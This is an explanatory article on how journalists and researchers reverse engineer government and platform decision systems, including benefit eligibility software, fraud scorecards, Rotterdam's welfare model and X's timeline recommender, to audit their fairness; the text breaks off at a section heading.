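# Reverse engineering deployed decision systems to audit their fairness and set requirements for redesign

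## What it means to reconstruct a decision system from outside

In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) opened a review of a 64-year-old Bristol woman's universal credit, the main working-age benefit, for at least the third time since August 2024. "Why are they constantly harassing me?" she asked in Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026). She could only guess that her poor health and history of trauma made her an easy target.

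The review came from Targeted Case Review, a programme against fraud and error. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect it to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. DWP is testing an AI model to help choose which claims to review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In October an MP had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, what proportion officials upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (a trait, such as sex, race or disability, on which equality law forbids discrimination). DWP gave none of those figures, replying in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That reply can be consistent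 with the reported test, since a model might choose the claims that staff look at and staff might then choose which to refer. The Bristol case does not show that a model was involved. An official, a fixed rule or a random draw may have selected the claim, and the claimant could not tell these apart from selection by a model. Stevens, in *Risky business*, describes claimants who lost their benefit for months after DWP flagged them as a high fraud risk.

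Reverse engineering a decision system means using its behaviour, code or documents to find out how it works and what its makers built it to do. External auditors do most of this work. They are reporters, academics, campaigners and regulators who belong to neither the system's developer nor its deployer, the organisation that uses it to make or guide decisions. They study software that picks claimants for fraud checks, sets pay, scores borrowers or directs police. Usually they want to know whether a system treats one group worse than another and, if so, what a replacement would have to do differently.

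### Analysis that changes nothing

Reverse engineering began with hardware. Engineers took apart products for commercial or military advantage and tried to deduce the design decisions behind them, as Nelson (1996) recounts in *A Survey of Reverse Engineering and Program Comprehension*. Software engineers took it up because most of them work on programs somebody else wrote. Rugaber (1994), in *White Paper on Reverse Engineering*, cites estimates that maintenance takes 50% to 80% of software resources. Programmers spend 47% of their time on an enhancement, and 62% of their time on a correction, trying to understand the existing program.

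By 1990 people were using the vocabulary so loosely that Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross published a taxonomy to settle it. Their definitions remain in the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*. Reverse engineering a system means analysing it to identify its parts and how they relate, and describing it either in a different notation or "at a higher level of abstraction". A more abstract description leaves out detail but keeps the purpose. For example, several hundred lines of code that compare strings and swap records become "put the customers in order of surname". A useful description of a fraud model might be that each claim gets points for a recent change of address and for self-employed income, and every claim above 70 points goes to an investigator.

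Reverse engineering examines a system without changing it, while re-engineering examines the system and then rebuilds it in a new form. In an audit, different people usually do the two jobs. A reporter may work out why a model keeps flagging single parents, but the deployer has to rebuild the model before those parents benefit. To do that, the deployer needs a fairness requirement (a checkable statement of how the system must treat people) and a specification of what the software must do to meet it, neither of which can be found in the old code.

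Most auditors practise what Chikofsky and Cross called design recovery, in which the analyst combines what the system reveals with knowledge of the field, outside information and deduction. Rugaber describes one such procedure, Synchronized Refinement, which he developed with a colleague. The analyst guesses at a design decision from the documents or from knowledge of the business, then looks for the code that implements it. If the code doesn't match the guess, the analyst revises the guess and looks again. This took a great deal of labour on a working system of ten thousand lines of Cobol, but repeatedly comparing what the documents describe with what the system does suits an audit well.

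Rugaber also warns that there may be no coherent design left to find. Years of fixes and additions degrade a program's structure, and its original purpose may have changed or split into several. Nelson describes organisations whose written procedures are so out of date that staff consult the software to learn their own rules. If a benefits agency is in this position, it may fail to explain a flag because its staff don't know the reason either, rather than because they are keeping it secret.

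### From maintenance to journalism

Nicholas Diakopoulos's *Algorithmic Accountability* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014) considers investigators who, unlike a system's maintainers, don't have the source code. It describes several ways that requests for disclosure can fail. Companies claim trade secrets, and the US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold third-party software on that ground. Deployers worry that people will game a published rule. Even when an agency releases old code, running it may require a machine that nobody has any more. The report therefore proposes that journalists treat the system as a black box, varying the inputs and observing the outputs to form a theory of what happens in between.

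What a journalist can learn about a decision system from outside depends on whether they have access to its inputs, its outputs or both. Diakopoulos had access to both when he studied search-engine autocomplete. He sent Google and Bing 110 sex-related words, noted which ones returned no suggestions, and then added the word "child" to see what the filters let through. For New York City's teacher rankings, news organisations had only the outputs, which they got through a freedom of information request. The scores looked very noisy, with a correlation of only 24 percent between a teacher's results for different pupils or classes. The news organisations could not tell why, because the city had not released the ranking criteria. Diakopoulos considered having only the outputs the most common situation for data journalists, and he advised them to back up their input-output analysis with interviews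 and documents.

### Inputs, rule and design choices

An auditor may try to recover the inputs a system uses, the rule that combines them, or the design choices behind the rule. Evidence that establishes one of these can leave the others unknown.

It can be hard to tell from outside which inputs a system uses, because inputs are often correlated. In 2012 the investigative newsroom ProPublica collected thousands of variants of the Obama campaign's emails from readers, who also answered a survey about themselves. Its journalists compared the emails with the answers to infer how the campaign targeted people, and in one instance they reported that it was targeting by age. After the election they learned that the campaign had used donation history, which was correlated with age. The same mistake could ruin a fairness audit. Auditors are often concerned about proxies, which are inputs that carry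 information about a protected trait, as language skill can about ethnicity. A model that never receives anyone's ethnicity can still sort people by it, so deleting the ethnicity field does not remove the effect of a language test. An auditor who can choose the inputs is better placed than ProPublica was, because changing one input while holding the rest fixed separates the effects of correlated inputs.

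The rule turns inputs into a decision. It can be a short list of conditions, a points table or a trained model with many learned weights. Knowing which inputs a system uses reveals little about its rule. Two fraud models may both use age, for example, but youth may raise the risk score in one and lower it in the other. *The Wall Street Journal* came close to recovering a rule by loading shopping websites from many simulated locations. At Staples, an office-supplies chain, distance from a rival's store accounted for about 90% of the pattern in prices. The remaining tenth is hard to explain because retailers run experiments on their own customers, and those experiments look like noise to an outsider.

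People make at least three choices that shape a trained model's rule. The *target* is what the model learns to predict, and "claims on which an investigator found an error" is a different target from "fraud". The *training data* are the past cases it learns from, which may mostly involve people the agency already suspected. The *threshold* is the score above which the system flags a case. A lower threshold flags more of the people the system should catch, but also more people it shouldn't. Diakopoulos observes that whoever sets that balance favours some people over others.

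A system's target is hard to identify because designers can rarely measure what they care about. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the *construct space*, which contains the qualities a decision should be based on, from the *observed space*, which contains the data actually recorded. For example, a parole board may want to know a prisoner's propensity to commit crime but have only a family history of crime, and a college may want to know an applicant's grit but have only a survey score. An auditor with access to the running software can see which quantity was recorded but still has to work out what it was meant to represent.

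Motive is harder still to infer from behaviour. Scott Klein of ProPublica gave up on detecting gerrymandering by computer because, as he told Diakopoulos, "it is a motive, not a shape". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that culpability depends on intent in much of US law, and that tests of a system's outputs cannot establish what its developers intended. As an example of a consequential design choice, they cite a formula in Facebook's news feed that, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes and unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned the weighting in 2017.

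### How much the auditor can see

With *black-box access*, the auditor can feed inputs to a system and see the outputs, but cannot see inside it. With *white-box access*, the auditor can inspect the model or the code. Definitions of white-box access vary. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reserve "white-box" for the model's internals and class source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results as "outside-the-box" access. Cen and Alur count source code and training procedure as white-box. They also use "external auditor" for an auditor hired by the audited organisation and "third-party auditor" for an uninvited one.

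Many arrangements fall in between. The deployer may let the auditor see both the probability the model computes and the final yes or no, which is one kind of *grey-box* access. It may keep the model on its own machines and let the auditor run any analysis there without copying it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and it partly addresses concerns about leaks. Or the deployer may publish the system's structure without the learned weights. When X did this for its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of what a user sees comes from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere, but they still could not predict how the system would rank a given post.

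Some auditors have less than black-box access. They have a file of past decisions and can see the system's outputs for the people in it, but they cannot submit test cases of their own. The teacher rankings were one such case, and the inputs were missing as well.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Training data, training procedures and model skeletons offer hints, but the same data or procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so auditors need the finished model to see how it behaves. Queries also expose few trade secrets, can test cases that have not yet come up, and still work when the developer changes the underlying system. Cen and Alur add that a company's recruiters can act differently for an auditor, whereas a queried AI system is guaranteed to behave as it would in practice.

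That guarantee is too strong because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases and leave the fault in place. The guarantee can also fail when no one acts in bad faith. Michael Keller, then at *The Daily Beast*, queried Apple's programming interface to find which misspelled words an iPhone does not correct. The phone itself corrected some words that the interface did not, so he had to script a simulated phone to type like a person before he could trust his results. Queries are good evidence about the system that answers them, but an auditor has to check that the same system makes the decisions about real people.

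Casper and colleagues also object that no finite number of queries can rule out a failure on an untested input. They add that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and that an auditor who sees only the final output cannot tell which component went wrong, which makes it hard to recommend a repair. They are mainly concerned with large neural networks. The first objection is weaker for a benefits model with a few dozen inputs, because an auditor can cover the realistic cases fairly well. The objection about components still applies in full. A flag for investigation may depend on a model, a filter that removes certain claims, and an official who works through the list, and any of them can introduce a gap between groups.

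### Measuring unequal treatment

Once auditors know what a system does, they have to count the people it affects. Suppose an agency's system covers two groups of 100 people each, and that 20 people in group A and 40 in group B warrant investigation.

| | How to work it out | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 100 | 100 |
| People who warrant investigation | | 20 | 40 |
| Flags | | 30 | 50 |
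| Correct flags | | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong flags | | 15 | 20 |
| Selection rate | flags ÷ people | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ people who do not warrant investigation | 15 ÷ 80 = 18.75% | 20 ÷ 60 = 33.3% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ flags | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| False positive share | wrong flags ÷ people | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it shows how the burden of being checked is distributed. The *false positive rate* is the risk that a person who has done nothing to warrant investigation gets flagged anyway, which is one in three in group B. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong. In group A, investigators find nothing in half the files they open. The *false positive share* is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people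 in the group.

Group B fares worse on three of these measures. Group A fares worse on the false discovery rate, so its members can complain that the agency investigates them on weaker grounds. The deployer can call the system even-handed because it catches 75% of the people it should in both groups. Each side's arithmetic is correct. The last three measures also have the same numerator, so a headline that 15% or 50% of a group were "wrongly flagged" could be describing the same 15 people.

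Better engineering would narrow these gaps but not eliminate all of them. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the fraction of the group who do not warrant investigation, which is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the two groups had the same false positive rate, their false positive shares would differ unless the system made no wrong flags. Equalising the false positive rates can also widen the gap in false discovery rates. If the agency improved the system for group B until its false positive rate fell to group A's 18.75%, while still catching 30 of the 40 who warrant investigation, about 11 of the 41 flags in group B would be wrong. Group B's false discovery rate would then be 27% against group A's 50%, a wider gap than before. When the true rates differ, an imperfect system cannot in general equalise all these measures.

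The invented table also gives the number of people in each group who truly warrant investigation, which auditors seldom know. In practice that number comes from past investigations, and the agency chose whom to investigate. Friedler and colleagues show how much a judgment of fairness depends on what one assumes here. They call a system fair if people who are close together in the construct space get decisions that are also close together. Nobody can observe that space, so guaranteeing fairness in this sense requires assuming that the records capture it almost without distortion, which they call "what you see is what you get". The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not really differ in the relevant respect, so a difference in the records is a sign of bias in how society or the agency produced them. Someone who makes the first assumption will read 20 and 40 as facts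 about groups A and B and see nothing odd in unequal selection rates. Someone who makes the second will ask why the agency found twice as much in group B, and will expect a non-discriminatory system to select from both groups at about the same rate. The records cannot be used to settle which assumption is right, because the dispute is over whether the records themselves are accurate.

Lawmakers sometimes choose the measure themselves. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, requires auditors to report selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and ratios comparing the groups. But Cen and Alur note that the city's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, or what counts as statistically significant. They propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The test starts from a presumption, for instance that the tool complies,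 and puts the burden of proof on the side that disputes it. The auditor decides in advance how much risk of a false accusation to accept.

An audit needs a fairness standard set in advance, because the same flags can make a system look fair or unfair depending on the measure, the groups compared and the size of gap people will tolerate. Even a complete reconstruction only describes what the system does, so someone has to set the standard separately.

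## Reading manuals, rules and source code

An auditor can sometimes reconstruct a rule-based system without running it, because its programmers worked from documents that describe the rule. A *functional description* sets out what the program checks and in what order. *Use cases* are worked examples, each giving the facts about an applicant and the answer the program should return. A list of variables shows which facts the program receives, and so which it cannot take into account. For a public benefit, a statute or decree also defines who is entitled.

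The auditor uses the program's documents to write a decision table, in which each row lists a combination of circumstances and the program's decision. The auditor then works out what the law requires for each row. Where the law grants the benefit and the program denies it, everyone whose circumstances match that row loses money they are owed. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, but the table is usually much shorter because one condition often determines the decision regardless of the others.

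Benefits software suits this approach because the law defines who qualifies for a benefit, so an auditor can check the software's answers against correct ones. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2024) points out that nobody can define the objectively correct results for a Google query. The paper gives a method for auditing benefits screening tools, which are websites that predict whether someone is eligible. The auditor submits a large set of realistic cases and compares the tool's answers with the legal ones. The method concentrates on bright-line rules, such as an income limit. Rules that depend on an official's judgment, such as whether a claimant has made reasonable efforts to find work, have no single correct answer.

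### BOSCO and the Spanish electricity subsidy

Spain discounts the electricity bills of vulnerable households through the *bono social*. Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) explains that customers apply through their electricity company, which submits their data to BOSCO, a government program that checks whether they meet the legal requirements. BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons for a refusal. It had to apply the rules in a decree of October 2017, BOE's *Real Decreto 897/2017* (2017). Existing beneficiaries had to register again by the end of 2018. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, close to 1.5 million people had been approved by then and over half a million refused, while an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria.

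Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, knew the eligibility rules well because it had built an online tool with Spain's competition regulator to help people apply. Its co-director Cabo (2020) recalls in *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain* that dozens of people then called to say they had been wrongly turned down. The calls alone could not prove that the software was at fault, because an electricity company might have sent the wrong data or a caller might have misread the complicated rules.

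In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code, functional description and test cases, but the ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical documentation and test results but refused the code, according to the timeline in Civio (2025). Civio has put the functional analysis and use cases online with the other case files in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

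Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) reports that these documents were enough to show that the ministry had designed BOSCO with errors that excluded people entitled to the discount. AlgorithmWatch gives the example of a retired widow who applied under the means test. Her status could entitle her to the discount even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO would automatically discard her application.

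A decision table makes this kind of fault easy to see. The one below simplifies three of the routes to the discount in the ministry's current guidance, MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*. A household can qualify if its income is within a limit that rises with household size. It can also qualify with a large-family certificate, in which case the electricity company does not check income for the ordinary discount, or if everyone in it who has an income is on a minimum retirement or disability pension. The last column shows the results of a hypothetical program that checks only the route the person applied under, which here is income.

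| Income under the limit | Large-family certificate | Minimum pension | The rules require | Program that checks only income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Grant | Grant |
| No | Yes | Either | Grant | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Grant | Refuse |
| No | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |

Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, and the program gets three of them wrong, two in the second row and one in the third. Someone like the widow would be in the third row. Every individual check in such a program can be correct, including the income limit and the arithmetic. The mistake is that the program stops after one route, although the law joins the routes with "or". A tester who examined only the income check would therefore miss it.

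The documents show what kind of person BOSCO refuses, but not how many such people applied. AlgorithmWatch blames the software for some of the half a million refusals, but other applicants may not have qualified. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) attributes low take-up to the faulty program, a complicated process and a lack of information about refusals. Separating these causes would require the case records.

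Design documents also don't show programming mistakes. A functional description may give the right income limit while the code uses last year's. Civio kept asking for the code to confirm or rule out further such errors, and in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release it. Cabo chose BOSCO as a first case partly because it is simpler than a machine-learning system, whose biases can be very hard to find. A trained model's rule comes from its training data, so no functional description states it.

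### A Dutch fraud score in a spreadsheet

No law sets the correct fraud score for a benefit claimant, so auditors have to compare a score with something other than the law. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used the *fraudescorekaart*, a fraud scorecard made up of a spreadsheet and a script, to sort claimants by risk. They often subjected people with high scores to extra checks, including unannounced home visits. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the scorecard after four months of freedom of information requests and rebuilt its calculations. The newsroom's *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes the result, which includes an interactive copy where readers can enter a person's details and see the score.

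The spreadsheet gave the auditors the weights as well as the list of inputs. The risk indicators included working as a taxi driver, living in a low-income neighbourhood and level of education. Anyone with a working copy can run a *controlled input test* by scoring the same record twice with one input changed. An auditor could enter a claimant from a wealthy district, move the same claimant to a poor one and see how much the score changes. The test matters because neighbourhood and education can both be proxies for ethnicity.

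The auditors could also examine the basis for the weights. Lighthouse Reports found no scientific evidence for them and no external validation of the calculations. Indicators such as "risk neighbourhood" came from subjective interpretation rather than statistics. The auditors cannot tell from the formula alone whether the scorecard found fraud more often than a random draw would have, or what the selection rates were for different groups. For both, they would need records of the people the municipalities scored.

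Lighthouse Reports spoke to Tamara, a benefit recipient in Horst aan de Maas, one of the municipalities that used the scorecard most. When she filled in the scorecard herself, she got a high score, partly because of her debts, and the frequent checks she had undergone closely matched the municipality's protocol for high scores. The reporters could not be certain what the municipality had entered about her, and even a perfect copy of a formula will give the wrong result for a particular person if the deployer used different data.

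The documents also led to a second system. The Netherlands phased out the scorecard nationally in 2020, and internal emails show officials worrying about how it looked after the country's childcare benefits scandal. But a group of five municipalities near Utrecht, and possibly others, kept using software called DPS-Matrix. Lighthouse Reports found that it contained the same scoring algorithm and spreadsheet, and its reporting partners tracked down the original developers to confirm this. A search for only the scorecard's old name would have missed it. After the reporters approached them, four municipalities said they would stop using the software.

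### Tracing X's timeline back through the code

The recommender that fills the For You timeline on X is too large to write out as a table. X published much of its code in 2023 and updated it in 2025. The release runs to about 615,000 lines and omits the learned weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) published an audit of it in November. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies that found only one in which researchers had read source code directly, and that study did not concern a recommender.

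They used what they call a backwards walk because reading every file in order would have been impractical. They began with the company's own help pages and public posts, which they treated only as hints about what to inspect. They then entered the code where it assembles the finished timeline and worked back to each component on their list. For each one, they did a *reachability check* to see whether the pipeline that X registers for the timeline ever calls it, and they set aside any component the pipeline didn't call. For the rest, they traced every signal upstream until they found its source in the release or reached something the release does not contain, such as an outside service or a setting stored elsewhere. They recorded each missing piece as a *dead-end*.

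They also put each component into one of four classes, according to how much of it an outsider can inspect.

| Class | What the release contains | Example from X | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours | How the component behaves |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, with working values set elsewhere | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow | What it does, but not how strongly |
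| III, interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model | That a decision happens, and what signals come back |
| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts | That something with this name exists |

Bekavac and Mayer follow a single post through the system. It is a reply, written by someone with the blue checkmark that X now sells by subscription, and the viewer does not follow the author. The code discards the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, which is a Class I rule. It then fetches the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the post fits the viewer's interests and, if the Grok layer is switched on, Grok's labels. All of these come from outside services. A model called Navi, also outside the release, predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The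 code multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and then lowers the total twice, once because the viewer does not follow the author and once because the post is a reply:

score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅)

Together, the two factors reduce the reply's score to 56.25% of the original. But the 0.75s are only defaults in the code, and X can override them on its servers. The probabilities (the p's) come from a model that nobody outside X can see. The release contains 30 engagement weights, all with a default of 0.0, and if X ran the system with those values, every post would tie at zero.

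The weights in a ranking formula can change which post appears first. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 5% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B 0.08, so A appears first. In the documentation that accompanied X's 2023 release, a reply has 27 times the weight of a like. With that weight, A scores 0.37 and B 0.86, so B appears first. The code is the same in both cases, so an auditor who has the formula without the weights knows that X rewards engagement but cannot tell whether it favours posts people like or posts people argue with.

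The same gap can appear in a benefits system. Suppose an agency publishes the points its fraud model gives for each circumstance but withholds the threshold for an investigation. A claimant with 50 points cannot tell whether that score leads to an investigation, because the threshold could be 40 or 70.

Configuration also determines which parts of the system run. In the released code, the Grok layer is off by default, as are the four filters that would remove posts Grok labels as spam, gore, adult or violent. Another Grok label records a post's political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, since no filter, scoring factor or model input uses the label. However, the code can log how many posts of each leaning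 a particular viewer received. This logging is also off by default, and they could not establish whether X has turned it on or what other services do with the counts.

### Thirteen dead-ends and 36 false ones

The audit found 13 dead-ends in code that the timeline depends on. They include the two ranking models, the prompts and model that produce Grok's labels, the definitions of those labels, the source of the evergreen table, and the working values of the 30 weights. The release does not define what makes a post "slop" or "low quality". An auditor would need the stored labels as well as the prompts and the model, because X stores one label per post and a language model can label the same post differently on another run.

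These gaps most directly affect whether an auditor can tell if people who pay get more reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of checkmarked authors by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. In the 2025 release, those boosts have either been removed or sit in code that no longer runs, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. Its effect could be large or zero, and it could even lower a score. Bekavac and Mayer say that scores for matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off would resolve the question, but only someone with access to the model can run this controlled input test. The audit is most useful here because it replaces a general suspicion of favouritism with a precise request that X or a regulator could answer.

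The audit would also have gone wrong without the reachability check. When X rebuilt the timeline in 2025, it left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the current release does not define. Bekavac and Mayer found all 36, with their names and defaults, in the July 2023 version. The references were left over from an incomplete update, but a reader would naturally assume that X was withholding the values. One of the parameters had let posts by verified authors skip a requirement that somebody in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author. A careless reader could have reported this as a current privilege for paying users, and Bekavac and Mayer say that their method would have produced such findings without the check. Rugaber's warning about programs that decay through years of additions also applies to published code.

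### Whether the published code is the code that runs

The deployer decides what goes into a published repository and when to update it. The program that makes the decisions stays on the deployer's servers, where outsiders cannot compare it with the published copy. Bekavac and Mayer's reachability check shows which components the released timeline uses, which may differ from what X has deployed. In March 2023 X's chief executive said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository has had two substantive updates since its first release, in July 2023 and September 2025. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse because they had already started and X's help pages still referred to the older one.

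An outsider can test for a mismatch by looking for behaviour that the published code rules out. If an ordinary ranked post appeared in the timeline three days after its author wrote it, the 48-hour rule in the release could not be the rule in force. Finding no such contradictions is weaker evidence that the code matches the system, since no set of tests covers every case. Behavioural tests also need code audits, which narrow down the parts of a system that could be causing a result. Earlier studies of X's outputs found, for example, that its algorithm amplified low-credibility content, but they could not identify which part of the system was responsible.

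### What public registers leave out

An auditor first has to know which system to ask about. Many governments now publish algorithm registers, which list the software their agencies use. A good register would give each system's inputs, its purpose and the office that holds its documents. Two studies from 2026 found that registers leave out much of what an auditor needs.

Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, turned a detailed proposal for a German national register into checklists and applied them to the country's two main platforms. The federal administration's platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), has fields for data protection impact assessments, but agencies had left them blank, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, covers AI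 projects in research and industry as well as government, and publishes nothing about the risks of the systems it lists. Both platforms generally lacked information about training data and validation. Taking part is voluntary, and the researchers found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

Some of the most important systems may never qualify for a register. Peljto and colleagues cite a concern that registers limited to "AI" could exclude rule-based automation, including eligibility programs and deterministic scores. BOSCO and the Dutch scorecard are systems of this kind. Peljto and colleagues also cite research that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of existing entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

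Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries. The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About a quarter (24.4%) did not specify their data practices, and others mentioned only "internal documents" or data from SharePoint, an office file-sharing system. The register rarely described how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and many entries did not mention error or uncertainty even for tasks such as classification, where mistakes are unavoidable. The paper concludes that the register makes AI look like reliable office equipment rather than a source of decisions that people might want to contest. The study covered the text of the register rather than the systems, so an agency may well train its staff thoroughly but not have recorded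 it.

The main shortcoming of entries like these for reverse engineering is that nobody could write a decision table from them, but they can help an auditor decide where to send a request. The Canadian entries list each system's name, the organisation responsible, the developer and the collections of personal information it uses. One border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods uses 28 such collections, more than any other system on the register. An auditor choosing one Canadian system to examine closely might reasonably start with that tool.

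### What coding agents change

The labour of reading code used to limit what anyone could audit. Rugaber's work on ten thousand lines of Cobol was a substantial project, and the X release is about sixty times that size. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references between files, then verified every claim about the code themselves. Verification is still necessary because an agent, like a person, can mistake an abandoned pipeline for a live one.

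Agents can also help when there is no source code to read. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions, usually losing the comments and most of the names. *Decompilation* turns these instructions back into readable code. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) reported that hobbyists were using AI to decompile commercial video games, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that games suit agents well because the agents can check the result automatically against the original. An agent can write a candidate version, compile it, compare it with the original program, correct the differences and try again, without a person judging each attempt.

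An auditor who has a copy of the program can do the same. A vendor may have installed scoring software on a municipality's computers without handing over the source code, or a company may put part of its decision logic in a phone app. In such cases, refusing to disclose the source code protects much less than it did a few years ago, because the auditor can rebuild the code, check it against the program and look for the thresholds and conditions that affect people. If the program fetches its weights from a server, however, the rebuilt code will lack them, as X's release does.

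Decompilation shows what a program does, but not why its makers wanted it to do that. The original names are often lost, so the agent has to invent new ones, and a variable it labels "neighbourhood risk" may have meant something else to the programmer. Comparing the decompiled program with the original can confirm that they behave the same way, but not that the label is correct.

When the system runs only on the deployer's servers, auditors have no copy of the program to decompile. The electricity companies send BOSCO an application and receive an answer, and X's users receive a finished timeline. A coding agent could write a program that imitates either system, but could check it only against the outputs it had collected.

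## Testing a copy of the model

An auditor who has a copy of the deployer's model can score anyone, real or invented, as often as necessary, without building an imitation of the model. The scores come from the same calculation that selected people for investigation. Outsiders have rarely obtained a copy of a machine-learning system. The most complete example is Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, which Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* examined in 2023.

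### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

The reporters wanted the code that built a fraud model, the finished model and the data used to train it. They sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It also shared its list of variables, its own evaluations of the model and the handbook its data scientists used. Rotterdam released the finished model, a file that runs in the programming language R, only after long negotiations and the prospect of a court case.

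The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of charts showing the spread of values for each variable. When Lighthouse Reports opened the page's source code, it found the real records behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake and asked the reporters to delete them. They decided to keep the records in a secure location for the analysis and delete them after publication.

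Such luck is unusual. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) quotes a Michigan lawyer who was still unsure, ten years after the state launched a fraud-detection system called MiDAS, whether he had ever seen its actual algorithm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, obtained contracts for a commercial fraud model that required the vendor to deliver validation tests. When it asked for the test results, agencies refused or objected that the results were confidential.

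### From 315 inputs to one score

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city scored each of them between 0 and 1 with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, ranked them by score and referred the top 10% for investigation. It investigated about 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, fewer than the 10% it had referred, partly because it might skip someone it had investigated the year before. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

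The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship, and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about physical appearance. Around 20 inputs measured language. The training data came from people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

The model is a *gradient boosting machine*, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine branching yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns each person a value at the end. During training, each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Rotterdam's model adds up the values from its 500 trees and scales the total to produce the score.

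Because of this structure, the same input can affect two people differently. A tree might use language skills only for people under 30, so that poor Dutch raises a young person's score but doesn't change an older person's. Unlike the Dutch scorecard, Rotterdam's model has no single weight for being a woman or a parent, so the auditor has to run it on many people to measure how these traits affect their scores.

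### Comparing the scores of real groups

Lighthouse Reports began with a simple comparison. It scored every record in the training data, found the score that separated the top 10% from the rest, and worked out what share of each group was above that line. If 17% of parents are above it, parents are over-represented by a factor of 1.7. Statisticians call the standard behind this comparison *statistical parity*, and a model meets it when the selection rates of the groups are equal:

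P(flag | woman) = P(flag | man)

Parents were over-represented among the people flagged by a factor of almost 1.7. People with financial problems were more than twice as likely to get a flag as people without them, and people who had not passed the city's Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely as those who had. One input recorded the language a person spoke, using codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and they were also over-represented among the people flagged.

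This comparison cannot show which input is responsible, because parents differ from other people in many ways.

### Scoring everyone twice

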